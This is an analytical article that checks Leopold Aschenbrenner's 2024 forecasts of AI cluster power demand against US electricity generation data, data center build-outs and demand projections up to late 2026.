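# Flat US electricity generation as a constraint on gigawatt-scale AI clusters

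## Aschenbrenner's argument and its arithmetic

A training cluster is a large set of AI chips wired together, usually on one site, to train one model. The computing power of the largest sites has more than tripled every year since 2024, and their electricity use has more than doubled. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the growth of these clusters with US electricity generation, which had barely grown for a decade, and argued that power would be the main supply limit on AI.

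Aschenbrenner, a German researcher then in his early twenties, worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI systems would be able to do AI research themselves by 2027. He then founded a hedge fund of the same name. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, the fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, but Aschenbrenner's 24 November letter to investors still gives a very short timeline for superintelligence. The loss followed bets on AI stocks made with borrowed money, so it has little bearing on whether he was right about electricity.

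Aschenbrenner makes the power argument in a few pages of one chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Three months earlier, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) had already written in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that data centers, not chips, were holding back the AI build-out. Aschenbrenner added a dated forecast and compared it with total US electricity generation.

### Units

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy use or supply equal to one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year. Builders describe clusters in gigawatts and statisticians report national production in terawatt-hours, so comparing the two requires this conversion. Generating capacity, the most power that plants could supply at one moment, is also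 measured in gigawatts, but it is always higher than average output because plants do not all run at full power all year. Aschenbrenner compares amounts of energy and does not use capacity.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of computing power equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Aschenbrenner treats one B100, the H100's successor, as at least two H100-equivalents. A newer chip can therefore add computing power without a proportional increase in electricity use.

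### The cluster table

Aschenbrenner starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 on a cluster that outside estimates put at about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An H100 is equivalent to two or three A100s, so the cluster comes to between 8,000 and 12,500 H100-equivalents, which he rounds to 10,000. He then assumes that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2), or tenfold every two years, and that each H100-equivalent draws a constant 1 kW. The last two columns here follow from those inputs and his figure of 4,250 TWh for annual US electricity production.

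| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Energy in a year | Share of US production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 0.09 TWh | 0.002% |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 0.9 TWh | 0.02% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 87.6 TWh | 2.1% |
| 2030 | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW | 876 TWh | 20.6% |

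The 2022 cluster's 10 MW would supply about 10,000 average homes, or about one home per H100-equivalent. The 2024 cluster would use as much electricity as 100,000 homes. The 2026 cluster would take the whole output of the Hoover Dam or a large reactor, and the 2028 cluster would use nearly as much as Washington state, which Aschenbrenner puts at 92 TWh a year. If the 100 GW cluster of 2030 ran at full power all year, it would use 876 TWh (100 GW × 8,760 hours), or 20.6% of the 4,250 TWh the US generates annually.

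Almost all of the national problem comes from the 100 GW cluster in the bottom row. Of that 100 GW, 90 GW is added between 2028 and 2030, so if the trend slips by two years, the 2030 cluster would use 2% of US electricity production instead of 20%. Aschenbrenner calls the figures rough, and he does not think a cluster that large is necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He considers it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing $100 billion or less would be enough. The trillion-dollar cluster is for what comes after AGI, or for the case where AGI proves harder than he expects.

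### The constant kilowatt

An H100 by itself draws 700 watts. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that it draws about 1,400 watts with its share of cooling, networking and storage. His assumption of 1 kW is therefore already optimistic. At 1.4 kW, the 2030 cluster would need 140 GW, or 29% of US electricity production.

But Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading AI chips have doubled their computing per watt about every two years. Going from 1.4 kW to 1 kW accounts for exactly one year of that trend, but the table runs for six years after the essay's publication. Aschenbrenner keeps the electricity needed for a given amount of computing fixed in the table, even though he assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year to reach his cost of $1 trillion in 2030.

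If instead 1 kW is right for 2026 and efficiency then improves by 40% a year, the 2028 cluster needs 5.1 GW and the 2030 cluster needs 100 ÷ 1.4⁴, or about 26 GW. That is 228 TWh a year, 5.4% of US production. Cluster power would still grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, so it would reach 100 GW only about twenty months later than it would without the efficiency gains.

Aschenbrenner has two replies. He expects most of the easy gains to run out once chip designers have specialised their chips for AI and moved to the lowest workable numerical precision, leaving only slow improvements in manufacturing. If a breakthrough did come, he would expect developers to use the same power to get more compute. This reverses the table's calculation, which starts with a compute target and works out the power needed. His second reply is plausible if more compute keeps producing better models, but someone would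 have to pay for the extra chips. With the efficiency gains above, a 100 GW cluster in 2030 would hold about 384 million H100-equivalents and cost nearly $4 trillion at the table's price of roughly $10,000 each.

Operators' behavior since 2024 lies between the two. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.4, which matches the efficiency trend, partly because Epoch works out most sites' computing capacity from their electricity supply and the efficiency of their chips. On this evidence, efficiency savings have slowed the growth of power. Other evidence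 favors Aschenbrenner. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at five times a year, well above his 3.2, so developers have found uses for more compute than he assumed. Some of that growth could come from longer training runs, which need more energy but not a bigger cluster.

An estimate of 1 kW per H100-equivalent is reasonable for 2026. The three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) have between 824 and 1,037 MW for their computing equipment. Dividing by Epoch's figures for their computing power, some of which are projections, gives between 0.8 and 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, before cooling. The assumption that the figure will still be 1 kW in 2030 is weaker.

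### All AI, and a mismatch of totals

The largest cluster is only part of the demand. Companies also need chips to run finished models for their users, and several companies are building at once. Aschenbrenner's other table covers total investment in AI, which he expects to double every year. He projects faster growth for the largest clusters because he expects a few leading developers to take a rising share of the chips. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips.

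| Year | Investment | H100-equivalents shipped | Power as share of US production | Chips as share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

The 100% figure compares AI's projected electricity use worldwide with US production, which Aschenbrenner uses as a "reference class". He is not forecasting that AI will use all the electricity in the United States. His investment and chip figures are world totals, and he concedes in a footnote that not all of this will be in the US.

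The table also has an error in the other direction, because its power column covers only each year's new chips and omits older ones still running. At 1 kW each, the 100 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2028 need 100 GW, which is the table's 20%, and the other rows work out the same way. With shipments doubling annually, the older chips would together need about as much power as the new ones. If half the world's AI chips were outside the United States, the two errors would roughly cancel.

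One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is probably also low for the world's AI chips as a whole. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips alone need over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers, including all their other equipment, have a capacity of about 30 GW, or about 2 kW per H100-equivalent.

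### From flat generation to a binding limit

Neither table shows a shortage, since a large share of current production is a problem only if production cannot grow to meet it. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The power needs of the largest cluster multiply by ten every two years, and the demand from running models comes on top.
2. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Utilities had raised their forecast for the next five years, but only from 2.6% to 4.7%.
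3. There is little spare supply, and long contracts tie up much of what exists. A new nuclear plant takes a decade. Aschenbrenner wonders when technology companies will start buying aluminum producers for their power contracts (one smelter he cites uses 930 MW).
4. Chip supply is more flexible, because AI takes less than a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge production and could displace other customers.
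5. So power runs short before chips do.

Official statistics can settle only the second step, which is a claim about the past. The 5% figure alone does not support the inference from "has not grown" to "will not grow in time". Power plants produce what customers use, so generation would also have stayed flat over the decade if demand had not grown. The inference therefore depends on the third step, which concerns contracts and construction times.

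The fourth step is shakier than it looks. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, AI in 2028 would need the equivalent of TSMC's entire 2024 leading-edge output but only a fifth of US electricity, so on shares alone chips run out first. He puts power first because he thinks chip production can adjust faster. TSMC had roughly doubled in five years, and nearly half of leading-edge chips go into smartphones, which sit idle most of the time and use little electricity. Switching that production to AI would raise electricity demand, because AI chips run day and night. He also grants that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, two specialised stages of making an AI chip, would limit chip output in the near term. Which runs out first therefore depends on whether power plants or chip factories can be built faster. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of the essay's forecasts, counts this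 one as borne out, but researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that finding the power would be "a lot easier" if developers could spread a training run over 100 locations, since each would need 1 GW instead of 100. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers, according to a Google report quoted in *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*. Epoch AI has since outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading the load helps with local grid connections, which require studies, approvals and equipment before a large customer can use the grid, but a 100 GW run would still need 876 TWh a year nationally.

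Aschenbrenner still thought the United States could build the clusters. He called it "totally possible" with natural gas and described the barriers as "entirely self-made", meaning the climate commitments of government and technology companies, and the slow processes of permitting, utility regulation, federal rules for transmission lines and environmental review. He worried that developers would otherwise build in the Middle East, where authoritarian governments were offering power and could seize the sites or steal the models. He was arguing for a change in policy, and used flat generation as evidence of how much would have to change.

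Growth of 5% over ten years is about half a percent a year, or some 200 TWh in total, enough to run 23 GW of the 100 GW cluster. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that this is a net figure, since new renewable plants partly replaced old fossil-fuel plants that closed. He guesses that gross additions were closer to 1 or 2% a year. If those percentages refer to generation, that is 43 to 85 TWh of new output annually, available to AI only if the old plants stay open. At the upper end, one year's additions would nearly power the 2028 cluster, while the 2030 cluster would need ten years of additions.

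## What the US generation data show

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, has annual figures for US electricity going back to 1949. Its broadest measure is net generation, the electricity that all power plants of at least 1 MW produce, less what the plants use themselves. Each row below compares one year with the year a decade earlier. The figures up to 2012 come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018), those for 2013 and 2014 from *Electric Power Annual 2023* (2024), those for 2015 to 2023 from *Electric Power Monthly* (2025), and those for the last two years from EIA's 2026 releases.

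| Start year | TWh | End year | TWh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4,055 | 2015 | 4,079 | +0.6% |
| 2007 | 4,157 | 2017 | 4,035 | −2.9% |
| 2009 | 3,950 | 2019 | 4,131 | +4.6% |
| 2010 | 4,125 | 2020 | 4,010 | −2.8% |
| 2012 | 4,048 | 2022 | 4,231 | +4.5% |
| 2013 | 4,066 | 2023 | 4,183 | +2.9% |
| 2014 | 4,094 | 2024 | 4,309 | +5.3% |
| 2015 | 4,079 | 2025 | 4,430 | +8.6% |

When Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, the latest full year of data was 2023. Generation grew by 2.9% over the decade to 2023, so his "barely 5%" was, if anything, too high. With the data he had, growth comes close to 5% only if the period ends in 2022 or starts in 2009, a recession year in which output fell by 4%. From its 2007 peak, output grew by only 0.6% in sixteen years. The choice of years changes the percentage a lot but not the conclusion, since no ten-year period ending between 2015 and 2023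 has growth above 4.6%. Only the last row of the table is clearly inconsistent with his claim.

These totals leave out rooftop solar panels and other systems smaller than 1 MW. Small solar systems produced 14 TWh in 2015 and 93 TWh in 2025. Including them raises the growth in generation over that decade from 8.6% to 10.5%.

Output grew much faster in earlier decades, by 127% in the 1950s, 102% in the 1960s, 49% in the 1970s, 33% in the 1980s and 25% in the 1990s. The 1980s figure is slightly too high because EIA widened its coverage in 1989. The percentages fell mainly because the base was growing. Each of the four decades from 1960 to 2000 added between 748 and 776 TWh. A 100 GW cluster would use 876 TWh in a year, more than the country added in any of those decades.

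### Why output stood still

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, as EIA explains in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, so annual generation follows what customers use. According to EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025), demand stayed flat because more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services, which tend to use less energy, offset the increase from population and economic growth.

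Sales data fit this explanation. Between 2013 and 2023, customer accounts grew 10.6% but sales grew only 4.0%, so the average account used about 6% less. Household use fell from roughly 10,900 kWh per account to 10,300. Efficiency does not explain all of that fall. Household solar panels produced 49 TWh in 2023, or about 350 kWh per account, and household use also varies from year to year with the weather.

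The main objection to Aschenbrenner's use of the figure is that if Americans wanted little more electricity, flat generation is almost no evidence of how much more they could have produced.

The average US electricity price rose 5% between 2013 and 2020, from 10.07 to 10.59 cents per kWh, according to EIA. That was less than inflation, whereas prices should have climbed if supply had been holding demand back. There was also plenty of spare capacity. Coal plants ran at about 60% of their full output in 2013 but only 43% in 2023, largely because cheap gas undercut them. If the coal plants remaining in 2023 had run at the 2013 rate, they would have produced about 255 TWh more, enough for twenty-nine 1 GW clusters. Some of those plants are old and might not have managed that, but owners can run them harder when it is profitable. Coal generation rose by 13% in 2025, which EIA's *Solar power generation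 drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) attributes to cold weather and higher gas prices.

The objection is right about the past, but nearly two decades without growth could still slow the response once demand returns. Makers of turbines and transformers size their factories to the orders they expect. Utilities get used to replacing plants instead of adding to them, and regulators design their procedures for few applications. The law firm Foley & Lardner argues in *The Great Power Up* that the American grid, its suppliers and its permitting rules were not designed for sustained growth in demand.

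Recent investment and prices give this reply some support. *America's Electricity Gap* (2026), from the economics newsletter Apricitas, finds that investment in gas, coal and nuclear plants has been essentially flat for four years and remains well below its record, although demand has picked up. Electricity prices have risen more in the past four years than in the fourteen before. However, the price power plants pay for gas tripled between 2020 and 2022, which could explain part of the increase. The disagreement is about how quickly the power industry can return to its earlier pace of building. Generation totals cannot settle that, and figures for new plants are more useful.

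### Net and gross building

US electricity generation grew by a net 2.9% from 2013 to 2023, while other sources replaced a large amount of coal generation. Coal plants produced 906 TWh less in 2023 than in 2013, equal to 22% of all US generation in 2013. Gas, wind and solar together produced 1,091 TWh more, which is more than the 100 GW cluster would use in a year.

Part of that increase came from running existing gas plants more. Gas plants ran at 41% of full output in 2023, compared with 30% in 2013. Gas capacity also grew by 82 GW over the decade. At the 2023 rate, that new capacity and the growth in wind and solar together account for about 700 TWh of annual output. Spread over the decade, this is 1.7% of 2013 output a year, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's guess that gross additions ran at 1 to 2% a year.

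New output raises the total only if old plants keep running, and closures have slowed. Coal capacity shrank by an average of 12.5 GW a year between 2013 and 2023, or 125 GW in all. In 2024 owners retired only 3.6 GW, according to *Industry Data* from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. Apricitas attributes the slowdown to grids keeping coal plants open to meet demand. Owners still plan to close 13 GW more by the end of 2027.

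Meanwhile, construction has sped up. Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Nearly four-fifths of the planned capacity is solar panels and batteries, which can't run at full output around the clock, so the 2026 additions would fall well short of powering the 100 GW cluster.

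A GW of solar produces nothing at night and less than its maximum for most of the day. US utility-scale solar plants generated 296 TWh in 2025 (Utility Dive, 2026) while their capacity grew from 123 to 152 GW, so each GW yielded about 2.2 TWh. Wind yielded about 3.0 TWh per GW. Gas plants averaged 3.6 TWh per GW in 2023, but many run only when demand peaks. A gas plant running at 80% of full output all year would produce 7 TWh per GW, more than three times solar's yield. Batteries lose some of the electricity they store, so their net output is slightly negative.

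| Source | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Yearly output per GW (TWh) | Yearly output (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 2.2 | 93 |
| Batteries | 24 | below zero | below zero |
| Wind | 11.8 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Gas | 6.3 | 3.6 | 23 |
| Total | 86 | | about 150 |

At these rates, the record 86 GW would produce enough energy to run about 17 GW of clusters all year, but much of it would come at the wrong hours. Batteries can move midday solar output into the evening, but they do not add energy.

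Planned projects also fall behind schedule. Developers had planned to add 43.4 GW of solar capacity in 2026, but the November 2026 edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of only about 31 GW that year and another 40 GW in 2027.

### Growth since 2023

US net generation reached a record 4,430 TWh in 2025, up 2.8% from 2024, according to *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026). Some news reports, including *EIA: U.S. Sets New Record for Net Power Generation in 2025* (Wiseman, 2026), gave the total as 4.43 TWh, which is a thousandth of the correct figure and would run a 1 GW cluster for about six months. EIA has since corrected its announcement to 4.43 thousand TWh.

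Electricity sales rose in all three main customer groups, by 2.9% to commercial customers, 2.2% to households and 0.7% to industry. EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) puts the increases at 43, 32 and 8 TWh, respectively. The commercial group includes offices and shops as well as data centers, so data centers account for only part of the 43 TWh.

One year of growth would be weak evidence of a lasting rise, since output rose by 3.6% in 2018 and lost all of that gain by 2020. But output also grew by 3.0% in 2024, and EIA expects further growth in 2026 and 2027. According to RTO Insider's *EIA Predicts Strongest Power Demand Growth in Quarter Century* (2026), demand has not risen four years in a row since 2007.

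In November 2026, EIA forecast that electric-power-sector generation would grow 2.7% in 2026, to almost 4,390 TWh, and 1.2% in 2027. This series excludes plants that commercial and industrial firms run mainly for their own use, so its 2026 total is lower than the 4,430 TWh that all plants produced in 2025, even though generation is forecast to rise. For all plants, the same outlook gives 4,425 TWh for 2025 (a slight revision), 4,539 TWh for 2026 and 4,595 TWh for 2027.

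The slowdown in 2027 is mostly due to weather. Summer 2026 was hot, and EIA assumes a milder one in 2027, with less air conditioning in homes. In January it had expected growth of 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027, and both forecasts imply almost the same growth over the two years, a little under 4%. Commercial demand is steadier. Sales to commercial customers in the first half of 2026 were 3.3% higher than a year earlier, while sales to households fell slightly. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reports that total generation in August was 6.8% above August 2025, but a single summer month is a poor guide to the trend.

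The rise of about 121 TWh in 2025 would run nearly fourteen 1 GW clusters all year, or the 10 GW cluster Aschenbrenner projects for 2028 with about 33 TWh left over. EIA's forecasts for all plants imply a further 114 TWh in 2026 and 56 TWh in 2027, enough for thirteen and six more 1 GW clusters respectively. These figures assume that AI clusters would take all of the new electricity.

US electricity generation has started growing again. If it kept growing by 2.8% a year until 2030, the country would produce about 656 TWh more than in 2025. That increase would cover three-quarters of what Aschenbrenner's last cluster, in 2030, would use at 100 GW. If chips keep getting more efficient at the recent rate, the cluster would need only 26 GW and would use about a third of the increase.

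China's electricity output has grown much faster. The investment firm Social Capital puts it at roughly 10,000 TWh a year, more than twice the US total, after an increase of over 600% since 2000. China passed the United States around 2010. A 100 GW cluster would use about 9% of Chinese output and 20% of American output. China has about four times as many people, so it still generates less per person, and its output grew to meet demand from its factories and cities. But that demand gave Chinese plant builders and equipment makers two decades of large, steady orders, which their American counterparts did not have.

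## Projections of AI power demand, and what has been built

By late November 2026, two data centers had more than 1 GW of power for their computing equipment, according to estimates by Epoch AI. These are its five largest sites:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
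| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Aschenbrenner's table has a cluster of 1 GW and 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so his forecast for that year was very close.

Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the power figures, which puts Abilene above 1 GW as well, at about 1.2 GW. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. Three had done so by late November, and the other two, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, were probably a little short. Epoch AI also correctly forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

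These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI reports that they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for Colossus 2 means a range of 890 to 1,744 MW. A large site is not necessarily one training cluster. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with the AI developer Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and some of the chips may be running finished models.

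### From 1 GW to 2030

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that growth continues from 1 GW in late 2026, the largest site would have 2.3 GW in late 2027, 5.3 GW in 2028, 12 GW in 2029 and 28 GW in late 2030. Running at full load, a 28 GW site would use 245 TWh a year, equal to 5.5% of US generation in 2025. The largest site would reach Aschenbrenner's 100 GW in 2032. Starting from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW instead gives 35 GW in 2030, still far below his figure.

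Other forecasts are lower still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year, which pointed to 9 GW in 2030. That projection started from a 0.3 GW system in early 2025, and the power needs of the largest system have since grown faster than the trend. Doubling every year from Colossus 2's present size would give 20 GW in 2030. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research body, forecast that the largest training run would need between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. A training run may use only part of a site, so the largest site could need somewhat more power than that.

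The sites now under construction are behind even the ten-month trend. The largest on Epoch's list, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW for computing when it is finished in the second quarter of 2028, but the trend would require about 4 GW by then. Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started, and the fastest builders go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, so someone could still start a bigger site in time.

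The obvious candidate to match Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster is a campus in Ohio on the grounds of a former uranium plant. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for it in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The plan includes at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, but only the first 800 MW of computing is due in 2028, and construction runs through 2032. If the schedule holds, the campus will reach the size of Aschenbrenner's cluster four years later than he projected.

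### Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion program in which OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank are building data centers for OpenAI's use. When they announced it in January 2025, OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had passed that goal by April 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that only 0.3 GW was running that month, all of it in Abilene.

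| Site | Planned total power (GW) | Expected completion | Progress in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2026 | 0.3 GW running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Late 2028 | Roofing the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2028 | Frame and roof of the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
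| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Some cleared land |

Abilene has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the site's buildings, each with 103 MW of computing equipment. One building was running in September 2025, two in December and four by late May 2026. In September 2026 Oracle told investors it had delivered six, or 618 MW. Oracle gave no date for the last two, but Epoch counts them as running from 1 November, which it inferred from how long earlier buildings took.

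The project's builders finished the first two buildings in a year, faster than any project that the research firm Cleanview had measured. But the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling equipment problems, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* that construction at the Shackelford County site was well underway by October 2026.

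If the seven sites meet their dates, they will together have over 9 GW, close to the 10 GW of Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster but spread over five states. Epoch expects them to hold about 20 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as his cluster. The difference comes from more efficient chips. Abilene needs about 1.2 kW of total power per H100-equivalent, while Epoch projects a little under 0.5 kW for Shackelford County. The expected efficiency gain at New Carlisle is smaller. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the existing buildings need 1.27 kW of power for computing per H100-equivalent, and an extension with Amazon's next generation of chips, due in 2028, should need 0.96 kW.

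### AI's total power use

The roughly 30 GW of AI data centers that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 would use 263 TWh a year at full load, equal to 6% of US generation. Aschenbrenner's table gives 5% for 2026, so at first sight AI power demand reached the projected level a year early.

The 6% is an upper bound. Because of idle time and maintenance, AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, which lowers the total to 158 to 210 TWh, or 3.6 to 4.7% of US generation. That total is for the whole world. If half the capacity were in the United States, AI would use around 2% of US generation.

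His 5% also covers only the chips shipped in 2026, so the fairer comparison is with the capacity added that year. Epoch's 99 tracked sites had 20.4 GW of total capacity in late November. In September, when it tracked 86 sites, they held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing 20.4 by 0.44 gives about 46 GW worldwide. This estimate is crude. It is too high in one respect, because the larger set of sites must cover more than 44%, and too low in another, because the untracked sites probably have older chips that use more electricity for the same computing. A total of 46 GW would mean that AI added about 16 GW in 2026, compared with the 24 GW that Aschenbrenner's 5% implies.

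### Two ways to project demand

Forecasters who want a national figure for 2030 can start from the chips or from the power companies.

The first method multiplies the number of chips sold by the power each one draws, then adds the power used by the rest of the data center. Epoch estimated sales from financial reports and analysts' figures, and calculated that the chips' total power was over 10 GW at the start of 2026. Chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data center, so the total should be at least 25 GW, reasonably near Epoch's separate estimate of 30 GW.

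Chip sales are a poor guide to where electricity will be needed, since buyers can install the chips in any country or store them until a building is ready. Extrapolating from chip sales is a bigger problem. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, the power needed for each year's chips grows about 1.8 times a year. If total capacity grew at that rate from 30 GW, it would reach around 540 GW at the end of 2030, more than the combined average output of all US power plants. Aschenbrenner's table puts AI's power demand at 100% of US electricity production that year, so the chip trend supports his figure for AI as a whole much better than the site trend supports his 100 GW cluster.

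It is unclear whether anyone would pay for another 510 GW. Epoch estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion, or about $26 billion per GW once overhead is included. At that price, another 510 GW would cost about $13 trillion. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports a far more cautious forecast from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA expects demand only to double, with $4 trillion of spending. It counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW.

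The second method adds up the requests that data center developers make to utilities for a grid connection. These requests show where the load will be, but their total can overstate demand. A developer looking for the quickest connection may apply to several utilities for the same project, and some applicants have neither a tenant nor the money to build. Developers also tend to request the most power they might ever need. Utilities have some reason to believe the requests, because regulators let utilities earn a return on what they build. In 2025 AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, began requiring new data centers to pay for most of the power they reserve whether they use it or not, and the requests in its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Requests can also understate demand, since a site that generates all its own power may never apply.

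In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis model US data centers building by building instead of relying on requests, and compare the result with a forecast of chip demand. They expect the build-out to go "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These figures must be yearly additions, because the group also expects developers to buy over 50 GW of on-site generating equipment a year by 2029.

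The main projections measure different things:

| Forecast | Published | What it measures | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | December 2024 | Energy used by all US data centers | 176 TWh in 2023; 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute | August 2025 | Capacity of US AI data centers | 5 GW in 2025; 50 GW in 2030 |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | June 2026 | Yearly additions, all US data centers | 21 GW in 2026; 84 GW in 2030 |
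| IEA, reported by Morales | November 2026 | Power demand of AI data centers | Doubles by 2030 |

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) presents 11 cases running to 2050 as possible futures under stated assumptions, not as predictions. The baseline case assumes that laws in force in December 2025 remain so throughout, and EIA warns readers against treating it as the most likely case.

Lawrence Berkeley, a US government laboratory, gives the widest range. It estimates that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projects that they will use 6.7 to 12% in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The laboratory assumes that data centers use half their capacity on average, so its 2028 projection of 325 to 580 TWh corresponds to 74 to 132 GW. Assuming full load for the same capacity would double the energy estimate.

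The joint forecast from Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute quickly became dated. Most of the sites Epoch now tracks are in the United States, where they probably already have well over 10 GW, so reaching 50 GW in 2030 would require much slower growth than the tenfold increase in the forecast.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is at the other extreme. If its yearly additions grow at a steady rate between 2026 and 2030, they total about 236 GW over the five years. Running at 60 to 80% of capacity, those data centers would use 1,240 to 1,650 TWh a year, or 28 to 37% of 2025 generation. The forecast includes non-AI data centers, but that explains only part of the gap.

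### Why generation is not growing faster

Even the SemiAnalysis figure of 21 GW for 2026 looks hard to reconcile with official data. At full load all year, 21 GW would use 184 TWh. EIA expects US generation to rise by only about 115 TWh in 2026, and that increase has to serve every customer in the country.

Part of the answer is that new data centers open throughout the year. If they open at an even pace, the average one runs for six months of its first year, so 21 GW uses 92 TWh. Sites that opened during 2025 also use more power in 2026, because they run for the full year. Projecting SemiAnalysis's growth rate back a year gives about 15 GW of additions in 2025. Half of 15 GW plus half of 21 GW is 18 GW, or 158 TWh over a year.

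Data centers also draw less than their rated maximum. Epoch reports that they draw 60 to 80% of it, which would reduce the 158 TWh to 95 to 126 TWh. New buildings probably draw even less at first, since their owners need time to install and test the chips. Two buildings at Abilene looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch doesn't count them as running until late May.

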